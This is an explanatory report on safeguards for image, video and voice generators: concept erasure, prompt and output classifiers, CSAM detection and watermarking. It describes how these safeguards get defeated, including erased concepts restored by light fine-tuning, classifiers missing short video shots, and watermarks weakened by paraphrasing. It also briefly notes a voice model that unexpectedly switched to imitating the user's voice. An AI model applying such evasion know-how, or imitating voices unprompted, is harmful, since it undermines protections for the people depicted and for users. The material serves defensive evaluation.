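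These percentages are probably too high. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, because they had already seen some of the test results when they chose their settings, and the table counts the better of two versions of the test. When they fixed the settings in advance and repeated the test with cats erased by UCE, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 images, or 15%. With random changes of similar size, it found none. On FLUX.1-schnell, a newer image model, the score was 11 of 48, against 8 of 48 for random changes.

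A successful recovery also may not prove that the erased model still contains the concept. The added signal comes from the original model and carries information about the concept, so the erased model may be following that signal instead of using anything it retained. The low scores for styles are similarly hard to interpret, because a simpler intervention, which added the average difference between activations with and without the style, did bring back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner.

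LLM unlearning can be tested with multiple-choice questions, on which a model's score can fall to the level of guessing. Image tests have no equivalent baseline, and a detector may register a cat when another object has cat fur. In a small sample of images for the erased concept "cat", human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 after random changes.

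### Return after further training

None of the tests above changed the erased model's weights, but anyone who downloads a model can do so. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ping Liu and Chi Zhang in which light fine-tuning restored erased concepts. This is not surprising, because if 1,000 small updates can redirect a model away from a concept it can still draw, a similar number could plausibly undo the change.

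Unlearning in LLMs has the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that added safeguards, including unlearning, typically fail within several hundred steps of further training, whereas their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps. The likely reason in both image models and LLMs is that blocking or unblocking access to knowledge takes less work than building that knowledge.

An attacker may find it easier to restore an erased concept by retraining an image model than a language model, because the pictures are easier to collect than expert text. If the original model is also public, the attacker doesn't need to reverse the erasure. Gandikota and colleagues demonstrated ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights anyone could download. Erasure protects an open model only if the developer applies it before the first release and never publishes the earlier version.

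### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing a concept more thoroughly tends to do more damage to unrelated concepts. In Lu and colleagues' table, the three methods that best resisted the search of encoded prompts also scored lowest on unrelated concepts, between 52.2% and 60.4%, while the other four scored above 70%.

Gandikota and colleagues found similar damage with ESD-u. After they erased one of ten kinds of object, the classifier's average accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn reduced accuracy on the others from 75.8% to 49.4%, even though they included objects as different as a church, a parachute and a fish. Raising the strength η increased the damage. The next table shows how erasing nudity affected pictures of ordinary objects.

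| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 3 to 10 removes another 4 percentage points of nudity and more than doubles the damage to ordinary objects. FID again did not reflect the damage. With η = 1, FID on everyday captions improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68 (lower is better).

Studies disagree about which methods do the most damage to unrelated concepts. UCE preserved them best in Lu and colleagues' comparison. But *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which also compared UCE with ESD on objects, found that UCE erased the most and preserved the least. The result may depend on which concepts the researchers erased, how many they erased at once and which ones they told UCE to preserve. A developer therefore needs to run its own comparison on the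 concepts its customers use.

It isn't always clear what counts as damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles, such as Edvard Munch's. ESD's training target contains only the concept to be erased, so it doesn't specify how to treat related ones. *CRCE* (2025), which presents a later erasure method, criticises ESD for ignoring them.

### How newer methods perform

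Recent work tries to reduce the trade-off between thorough erasure and collateral damage. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that, for celebrities, copyrighted characters and artistic styles, no other method in its comparison did better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. It does not make this claim for nudity, which it also tested.

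*VisualErase* (2026) argues that many earlier defences, including RECE and STEREO, protect against particular prompts or embeddings when they should remove the process that leads to the picture. Lu and colleagues' completion test supports this criticism because it brought concepts back without a special prompt. It is uncertain how far the *VisualErase* method solves the problem until other teams test it in the same way.

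Another limitation is that most of the detailed measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, and the methods may not transfer to newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a study of offensive writing inside generated pictures, could not get ESD to work effectively on Stable Diffusion 3. It attributes this to the newer model's noise schedule, which disrupts the denoising path that ESD relies on. A supplier that cites results from an old model should be able to show that the method works on the model it sells.

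### When erasure is a sensible choice

Erasure is most useful for a concept with a name and recognisable features, such as a cartoon character or an artist's style. Most users ask for these by name, so redirecting the name prevents most unwanted pictures. An occasional failure may infringe someone's rights, but it is less serious than a sexual image of a real person. If the edited model draws similar characters slightly less well, many customers will not notice.

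The developer of an open model has a stronger reason to use erasure, because users can easily remove a separate filter or a change to sampling. To recover an erased concept, they must at least find a special input or train the model further. Erasure could also matter under the EU's ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images without significant technical modification. However, if a few hundred training steps undo the erasure, a regulator might not consider that retraining a significant modification.

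A hosted service has less need for erasure because its users cannot change the weights or the sampling procedure, and the operator can update a filter without retraining the image model. Erasing nudity may still reduce the number of violations that reach the filter, but it is unsuitable if the operator also wants to serve artists or medical teachers.

Erasure is a poor choice when harm depends on consent, because consent is not a visual concept that a developer could remove. Erasing a woman's name would not protect her if a colleague uploads her photograph. Erasure is also poorly suited to harmful combinations of acceptable concepts, such as children and nudity. Erasing children would ruin family pictures, and nudity was among the erased concepts that returned most often in Shi and colleagues' tests.

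## Checking prompts and outputs with classifiers

Unlike data filtering, retraining and concept erasure, a classifier leaves the generator unchanged. The operator places a separate model before the generator, after it or both, and blocks any prompt or output that this model judges to break the policy. Of the safeguards developed for LLMs, this one transfers best, because a classifier for finished pictures works the same way whether a diffusion model or an autoregressive model made them. An operator can even add one to a generator that it rents from another company. But the classifier has to handle pictures, video or sound, which are harder to classify than text.

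### From fixed categories to written policies

A conventional moderation model scores each item separately for every category of harm. OpenAI offers developers a free model of this kind through its Moderation API. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model accepts text and images, returns a flag and a score for each category, and can indicate whether the text or the image triggered the flag.

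Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is itself an LLM. It takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, labels the text "safe" or "unsafe", and names the category of any unsafe text. An operator can run it on both the user's message and the reply. For Constitutional Classifiers (2025), Anthropic wrote rules for which content it permits and forbids, used an LLM to generate a large set of training examples from those rules, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier scores an answer as the model generates it, so the system can stop the answer mid-sentence.

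Image filters began with a cruder method. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker in 2022, and CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives its purpose as identifying "NSFW" images. The same card has "More information needed" in place of a general description. The checker uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into an embedding e, then compares it with stored embeddings c₁, c₂ and so on, each of which represents an unwanted concept. It flags the picture if, for any concept i,

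(e · cᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖cᵢ‖) > tᵢ

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The threshold tᵢ can differ between concepts. If the cosine for any concept exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

The stored concepts concern sexual content, so a picture of a massacre can pass. Because the checker does not use the prompt, it also cannot distinguish an anatomy lesson from pornography if the two pictures look alike. To change the policy, a developer has to find new embeddings and tune new thresholds.

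More recent classifiers take the policy as input each time they run. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight text models with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Developers supply their own rules, and the models show their reasoning as they apply them, as McKay explains in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A rule might permit nudity in medical illustrations but forbid it elsewhere. To permit it in classical sculpture as well, the developer can add a sentence to the policy without retraining the model.

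OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subtle cases that small classifiers handle badly, and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier. It also suits cases where a careful, explainable label matters more than speed. Reasoning takes time, so a service with many users might run a small classifier on everything and send only the doubtful cases to the larger model.

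OpenAI applies the same idea to images. The monitor in its image products, which it calls a safety reasoning model, accepts both text and images. OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about the company's content policies.

### Two checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's April 2026 comparison of the two modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0 also shows in unusual detail how a prompt check and an image check work together. For each violating picture, OpenAI determined which check would have caught it, so both checks were judged on the same pictures. The instant-mode results included 685 such pictures.

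Of the 685 violating pictures, the image check caught 598 and the prompt check caught 529. At least one of the two caught 658, a combined recall of 96.1%, so 27 would have reached the user.

If the two checks failed independently of each other, the expected number of pictures missed by both would be

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27, about a third more. The errors overlap somewhat. The prompt check caught 78% of the pictures that the image check caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed. Some requests are probably hard for both checks, for example because the policy is unclear about them. Part of the difference could also be chance, since there were so few misses.

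The next table breaks down the results for both modes. The figures for violations caught by both checks, or by the image check alone, are calculated from the totals in the card.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
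| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected misses if errors were independent | 20 | 56 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe outcomes among all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Thinking mode has much lower recall but almost the same share of safe outcomes. Its recall is lower because each check caught less. The image check's recall fell from 87.3% to 76.9%, and the prompt check's from 77.2% to 47.8%. Overlapping errors do not explain the drop, since the 58 misses are close to the 56 that independent errors would produce.

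The likely reason is that the filters received harder cases. In thinking mode, safe completions turn many forbidden requests into harmless pictures before any filter acts. The most blatant requests are presumably the easiest to recognise and transform, and a prompt filter would have caught those too. The remaining violations tend to come from prompts that look innocent. The planning step may also add harmful details that were not in the user's prompt.

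The effect is easier to follow per 1,000 prompts. Instant mode produces about 220 violating pictures, of which the filters block 211 and miss 9. Thinking mode produces about 67, of which they block 58 and miss 8. Safe completions therefore prevent some 153 violations, but the number of blocked pictures falls by almost the same amount, and the number that get through hardly changes. The share that reaches users is the product of two rates:

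unsafe outcomes = violation rate × (1 − recall)

For instant mode this is 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%, and for thinking mode 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%.

Recall therefore depends on both the classifier and the generator. A filter with a recall of 96% may have a much lower recall after a company switches to a safer generator, even if the company's product has become no more dangerous. To compare two products, a buyer needs to know both the recall and the share of unsafe outcomes on the same prompts.

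In instant mode, 27 violating pictures passed both checks. Without the prompt check, 87 would have passed, and without the image check, 156 would have. The image check probably does better because many prompts produce an unsafe picture with some seeds and not with others. If a prompt produces unsafe pictures with 4 seeds out of 16, a prompt check must either allow all 16 pictures or block 12 harmless ones, while an image check can in principle block just the 4. The prompt check is still useful because stopping a request before the generator runs saves computation, and because it can catch intent that isn't visible in the picture.

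OpenAI's recall figures depend on the automated grader used to determine what counted as a violation. Violating pictures that both the grader and the filters miss are left out of the calculation. For example, if the grader and both checks missed 50 violating pictures in instant mode, the true recall would be 658/735, or 89.5%, instead of 96.1%. Having people label a sample without using the grader would reveal such a gap. The prompts were also deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often ordinary users receive violating pictures.

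### Photographs, lettering and the wait for a finished picture

For photo editing, a classifier needs both the prompt and the photograph. Suppose a user can upload either a picture of a shop mannequin or a classmate's school portrait, and can ask either to add a beach background or to replace the clothes with a bikini.

| | "Put a beach in the background" | "Change the clothes to a bikini" |
|---|---|---|
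| Shop mannequin | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Classmate's school portrait | Acceptable | Violation |

A user might upload a child's school portrait and ask an image model to show the child in a bikini. A system that checks the photograph and the prompt separately can block this violation only by rejecting all school portraits or all requests for bikinis, and either rule would also block harmless edits. A classifier that receives both inputs together can reject only the harmful combination.

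In Images 2.0, OpenAI's monitor blocked a request if any input violated policy. For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI added a check that analyzes the uploaded images and the prompt together to find malicious edits. It also began using LLMs to check the initial request against policy. On a new set of adversarial prompts, the share of violating pictures that got through was 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% and 1.41% for the two versions of Images 2.5.

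None of those differences was statistically significant. The test also can't isolate the effect of the combined analysis, because the generator changed at the same time and the card groups image-based requests with religious figures and jailbreak attempts. An operator that offers photo editing should therefore build its own test from pairs of photographs and instructions, including pairs like those in the table that differ in only one part. Scores from different sets of prompts shouldn't be compared, since the 1.64% for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the rate in the April test of the same product.

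Images 2.0 can also produce dense, legible text, so a user can ask for an infographic and receive a page of instructions. A text filter on the chat doesn't catch those words because they exist only as pixels, and a nudity classifier isn't designed to detect them. The output check has to read the text in the image and judge it as an LLM filter would judge an answer. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images after an expert found some infographics accurate enough to help a novice. Uploaded images pose the same problem, since a user can photograph a forbidden request written on paper.

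An LLM's output classifier can check a partial answer, but an image service usually has to finish a picture before checking it. The service therefore uses all the compute needed to generate each picture that the output check blocks, and the user has to wait for both generation and the check. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gives a generation time of as little as six seconds for low-quality images. A reasoning monitor that took three seconds would make that wait 50% longer.

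One advantage of the delay is that an image service can withhold the whole picture until the check is complete, provided that it does not display previews. By contrast, an LLM that streams its answer may already have displayed two dangerous sentences when the classifier reacts to the third.

### Video

Unlike a still image, a video changes over time and usually has sound. OpenAI's safety stack for Sora 2 ran classifiers on the prompt, then on frames from the finished video, written descriptions of the scenes and a transcript of the audio. It also included a reasoning monitor and classifiers for child sexual abuse material. Because the service was also a social app, the stack checked users' comments too.

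To test the stack, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts and ran them through a version of the model without refusals. The company then measured how much unsafe material the production safeguards blocked and how much harmless material they allowed. The table converts those scores into error rates.

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, without a person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
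| Nudity or sexual content, with a person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The self-harm row has the fewest misses and the most harmless videos blocked, which looks like the result of a low threshold. Political persuasion has the opposite pattern. Sexual content with a real person's likeness has fewer errors of both kinds than sexual content without one. Changing the threshold alone cannot reduce both, so either those cases are easier to recognise or the additional classifiers for real people helped.

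The scores are averages over whole videos, and the card doesn't specify how many frames the system examines, which could greatly affect what it misses. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. A classifier that examines one frame per second has about a 50% chance of missing a forbidden shot that lasts half a second. Checking every frame closes that gap but takes much more computation. It also doesn't catch harm that comes from movement, or from the combination of picture and speech, when each frame is harmless by itself. For instance, footage of an ordinary street becomes a hoax if a newsreader's voice falsely announces an evacuation.

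Image generators are beginning to face the same issue, because Images 2.6 can produce animated GIFs. Operators that add this feature should check whether their image filter examines the whole animation or only the first frame.

Transcripts preserve words but lose most other sounds, so a filter that checks only the transcript would let through a recording of someone screaming.

### Voice

Many of the problems in speech are in the words, and a text filter handles these well after transcription. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes such a system for ChatGPT's voice mode, which transcribed what the user said and what the model replied, ran OpenAI's existing moderation model on the text, and blocked certain severe categories. OpenAI was stricter about erotic and violent speech than about the same words in writing, because speech can be more evocative. It built separate filters for music,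 which a transcript does not capture.

Voice output posed a new problem because the model could imitate people's voices. In rare cases during testing, it broke off, for example by shouting "No!", and then continued in the user's voice. Someone could also have used the model to impersonate another person. A filter for forbidden voices would need recordings of everyone who had not agreed to be imitated, which would be impossible to collect.

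To prevent its voice model from imitating people without their consent, OpenAI recorded a few voices with actors and trained the model to use only those. It also built a classifier that compared the output with the approved voice while the model was speaking, and the system stopped the output if the two didn't match. The classifier needed no information about who was being imitated or whether that person had consented. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, a recall of 1.0. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were for an approved voice.

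A list of approved voices works for an assistant because the company chooses how it sounds, but not for a product that lets customers clone their own voices. For that product, the company has to check whether the speaker agreed to the cloning, for example by asking them to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, and a classifier can only support this check.

The GPT-4o classifier is no longer in use, but voice systems still check speech as it happens. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time and doesn't wait for the user to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes live checks on both sides of the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can redirect the answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. In more serious cases it can end the call.

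These graded responses suit a live conversation better than a simple block. A person who mentions suicide may need support, and a sudden silence could make matters worse. However, a live voice filter cannot withdraw speech the user has already heard. A filter on streamed text has the same weakness, but it has more time to act.

OpenAI's testers tried to break GPT-Live's safety training with these system-level checks switched off, which is a sound way to test the model. They found that it generally followed the policies on voice cloning and impersonation even without special safeguards. But their results do not show how quickly or reliably the live checks intervene. An operator would have to measure that separately, for instance by recording how many seconds of forbidden speech a listener hears before the interruption.

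### Finding known abuse images

Services that handle images also need tools for detecting CSAM. Hash matching finds copies of images that investigators have already identified, while classifiers estimate whether a new image might be CSAM.

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A simple version works like this:

1. A program shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 grey squares.
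2. It writes 1 for every square that is brighter than the average and 0 for every other square, which produces a string of 64 digits.
3. It compares this string with the strings on a list of known images and counts the digits that differ.
4. If the count is below a threshold, such as 8, it reports a match.

Saving a photograph at lower quality might change 3 of the 64 digits, so the copy still matches. Two unrelated photographs differ in about half the digits. Hashes used in practice, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, rely on more elaborate calculations. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, says that a service needs both a list of known hashes and the matching technology, and that some suppliers provide only one of the two. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the reporting hotline in the United States, offers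 lists of known material, including some made with AI.

Hash matching can identify uploaded files that are already on a list of known CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of it. The method is almost useless for newly generated pictures, because they are not yet on any list. Once someone has reported and verified such a picture, its hash can stop other people from uploading copies.

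### Finding new abuse images

Services depend on very few classifiers to detect new material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market. Most companies that disclose their outside classifier use either Google's Content Safety API or Safer, made by the child-protection organisation Thorn. Suppliers have had little incentive to publish error rates because they have few competitors and the images needed for testing are illegal to possess.

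In November 2026, OpenAI released another classifier, free to organisations it has vetted. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, it produces risk scores that help reviewers decide what to examine first, and a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated. That signal could help investigators determine whether there is a real child to find, although a generated picture can also depict a real child.

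OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. For example, if the old tool flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52, of which 20 would be abusive, and precision would rise from 20% to 38%.

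Precision matters here because people have to look at the flagged images, which can damage their mental health. As with training-data filters, precision depends heavily on how rare the material is. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 were abusive and that a classifier caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. It would find 36,000 abusive images and wrongly flag 4 million others, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. On a test set in which half the images were abusive, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. A supplier's precision figure is therefore of little use unless the buyer knows what mix of images it was measured on.

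Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports a figure from each:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

These numbers can't be combined because fal's result is precision at a high threshold, invideo AI's also depends on its rules for banning users, and SafetyKit's is recall for drawings and animations. OpenAI's comparison with its older tool doesn't establish overall recall either, because it doesn't account for images that both tools miss.

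In testing, the classifier was much worse at detecting abuse of Black children than of other children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) examines by race the results in the classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026). The main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images of Black children and between 10% and 16% of the others. If the test data resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected.

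Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, and want it to investigate the cause and demonstrate an improvement. But American racial categories do not measure appearance, so the labels may not show which visual differences cause the errors. Other suppliers don't release comparable cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers are better or worse. A company that chooses another classifier should ask for recall by group and treat a refusal as a reason for caution.

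Companies cannot easily run such a test themselves. OpenAI explains that testing AI models with CSAM is illegal in the United States, even if the material is simulated. For its new classifier, OpenAI partnered with NCMEC, which gave it controlled access to data from past cases. A small start-up has no such partner and will usually have to trust published figures or test with harmless substitutes, as Creţu and colleagues did.

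General moderation tools do not fill the gap. OpenAI's Moderation API has a category for sexual content involving minors, but OpenAI warns in its guide that the category applies only to text and that the API is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. A developer who uses the API with an image generator and sees the category in the results could easily assume that it covers images.

After a classifier flags an image, someone still has to decide what to do. Before OpenAI approves organisations to use its classifier, it asks them to have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes Coop, a free review tool that combines hash matching, Google's classifier and OpenAI's with a channel for those reports. OpenAI has also begun responding to some attempts to find abuse material in ChatGPT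 with a warning and a 24-hour suspension, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. To escalate penalties this way, a service has to connect each request to a user. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can do this by sending a stable, anonymised identifier with every request, which lets them stop one abuser without cutting off their other customers.

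## Marking outputs so that their origin can be traced

A classifier can block a picture that breaks a rule, but it usually lets through one that looks harmless, even if someone later passes it off as a photograph of a real event. To help people recognise such pictures, developers add provenance information, either as metadata attached to the file or as a watermark hidden in the content.

Hiding a mark is much easier in a picture than in text. A picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million colour values, and nobody will notice if most of them change very slightly. A short paragraph has perhaps a hundred words, and changing even one of them can make a sentence wrong.

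### Favouring green words

A well-known watermark for LLMs slightly changes how the model chooses its tokens. At each step:

1. A secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.
2. The system raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount δ.
3. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

If the green tokens had a combined probability p before the change, they now have

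p′ = p·e^δ / (p·e^δ + 1 − p)

When δ is 0.62, a green share p of 50% rises to a p′ of 65%. But if a red token has a probability of 99%, as one might after "The capital of France is", the green share rises only from 1% to 1.8%. Factual text therefore carries a weaker mark than a story. A larger δ would strengthen the mark but also make the model more likely to choose worse words.

The detector needs the key but not the LLM. It reconstructs the split at each position and counts the green tokens. In text written without the key, each token has about an even chance of being green, so n tokens should include about n/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(n/4). For g green tokens, the test computes how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

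z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

The table applies the test to two texts in which 65% of the tokens are green.

| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected without a mark | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 100 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 26 | 20 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Finding 130 green tokens in a 200-token text is strong evidence that the text was marked, because fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain at least that many. Finding 26 in a 40-token text is not strong evidence, because about one in 25 unmarked texts of that length would score as high. A university that treated the shorter text's score as proof would wrongly accuse about 400 of every 10,000 honest students.

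If 65% of a text's tokens are green, z equals 0.3√n, where n is the number of tokens, so the text needs about 180 tokens to reach a z of 4. If the model has fewer free choices and only 55% of the tokens are green, the text needs 1,600 tokens.

Editing also weakens the mark. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text, the expected number of green tokens falls to about 115 and z to 2.1. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, rates the green-list method as fragile to paraphrasing. It also lists a cryptographic method that does not reduce text quality and survives changes to about 40% of the text.

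### Spreading a mark over a picture

A simple image watermark works on the same statistical principle. The key assigns +1 or −1 to each of the n colour values, and a program raises or lowers each value by a small amount a. To look for the mark, the detector subtracts the average from every value, multiplies each result by its assigned sign, and adds them all up. The expected score is

z = a√n / σ

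where σ is the standard deviation of the colour values. Suppose σ is 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the program changes each of the 3.1 million values by a single step. The score is then about 35. Even a tenth of the picture would score 11, provided the detector could line it up with the pattern.

The detector often can't do that after someone resizes or rotates the picture, so newer systems train neural networks to write and read the mark. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system Google uses. An encoder f makes a faint change to a picture x, and a decoder g determines whether the mark is present. Training minimises

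E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The symbol τ stands for a randomly chosen everyday change, such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The decoder must tell marked pictures from unmarked ones even after such a change. The condition on d limits how different the marked picture may look from the original.

SynthID marks an image after it has been generated, so it works with both diffusion and autoregressive models. Other methods mark the image during generation. Tree-Ring puts a pattern in the initial noise, and Stable Signature retrains the decoder that turns the compressed image into pixels. These methods can save computation during generation, but they depend on the model's design. Some also require the detector to run the diffusion process in reverse, which takes a lot of computation for a service that checks many more images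 than it makes.

By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change. They set every detector to flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The table shows the share of marks found when each change was most severe.

| Type of change | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
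|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as cropping | 99.97% | 76% | 16% |
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99% | 100% |
| Several changes combined | 98% | 56% | 27% |
| All 30 changes | 99.7% | 83% | 67% |

StegaStamp resists compression perfectly but mostly fails on spatial changes, so a supplier that reported only compression results could be misleading. StegaStamp also left the most visible traces of any method in the comparison. SynthID-O did well on everything, but its developer ran the test, and the results cover ordinary edits, not deliberate attacks.

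As with classifiers for abuse images, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce too many wrong flags on a large platform, so the platform would need a stricter threshold or a second check.

SynthID can also hide a message of several bits, called the payload, which could identify the model that made a picture. The payload is harder to recover than the mark itself. Under the most severe combinations of changes, the decoder read only 89% of the bits correctly, although it still detected 98% of the marks. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white images are difficult, much like short texts, because they offer fewer places to hide a change.

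In an outside test by NewsGuard, Google's Gemini recognised all five Google-made images that had lost their visible marks. This result is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true recognition rate were only 60%.

### Signed metadata

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for provenance metadata, often shown to users as Content Credentials. The generator writes a manifest, a list of statements about how the file was made, edited and processed with AI. It then computes a fingerprint of the content and signs the manifest with a private key. A program that opens the file can use the signer's certificate to check who signed it and compare the fingerprint with the content to see whether anything has changed since signing.

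A manifest can hold far more information than a watermark, and nobody can forge its signature without the private key. Manifests also work for genuine photographs. The Leica M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

However, the manifest is easily lost because it is separate from the pixels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads among the things that strip it. The next table compares the manifest with SynthID.

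| What happens to the picture | C2PA manifest | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Survives only if the editing program supports C2PA | Nearly always survived in Google's tests |
| Compression | Often lost when a program re-encodes the file | Nearly always survived in Google's tests |
| Screenshot | Lost | Can survive, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) |
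| Upload to a platform | Lost on most platforms | Should survive ordinary compression and resizing |

A developer has good reason to use both methods because they fail in different ways. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) advises companies that deploy image generators to test whether the marks survive cropping, re-encoding and messaging apps. Companies can do this by sending sample files through the channels their customers use and checking whether the marks are still there.

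### What companies mark and what platforms show

OpenAI marks images from ChatGPT Images 2.5 with both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Gowal and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for DALL·E 3 but had not released it. Because OpenAI adopted a competitor's system, one detector can more easily recognise images from both companies.

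For Sora 2, OpenAI put C2PA metadata on every file and a visible moving mark on downloaded videos, and built internal tools to help recognise its own video and audio. Viewers don't need software to see a visible mark. Google similarly puts SynthID on all its AI-generated imagery, and its video generator Veo adds a visible mark and provenance metadata, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025).

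Other companies do less to mark their outputs. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examined sample files from several generators before uploading them to social media. An image from Runway had both C2PA metadata and a SynthID mark, and one from xAI's Grok had only the C2PA metadata. An image from Meta had a simple metadata tag labeling it as AI-generated, but no C2PA metadata or SynthID mark.

Even a well-marked file helps viewers only if the platform shows them the information. The news site Indicator published 516 test posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. For a later audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an Indicator journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label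 such material. The results were "inconsistent and often underwhelming", even on LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best.

The Washington Post tested eight platforms with an AI-generated video, according to the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, and it was in the video's description, where few viewers would look.

When a label is missing, we can't tell whether the platform destroyed the metadata or read it and showed nothing. Either way, better watermarks won't help much unless platforms look for them. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). We can infer little about the failure rate from that figure, because nobody knows how many AI-generated videos TikTok left untagged.

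### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the limits of each type of content.

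Jarovsky notes that the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and that small and medium-sized companies get the same relief as under the ban on intimate images.

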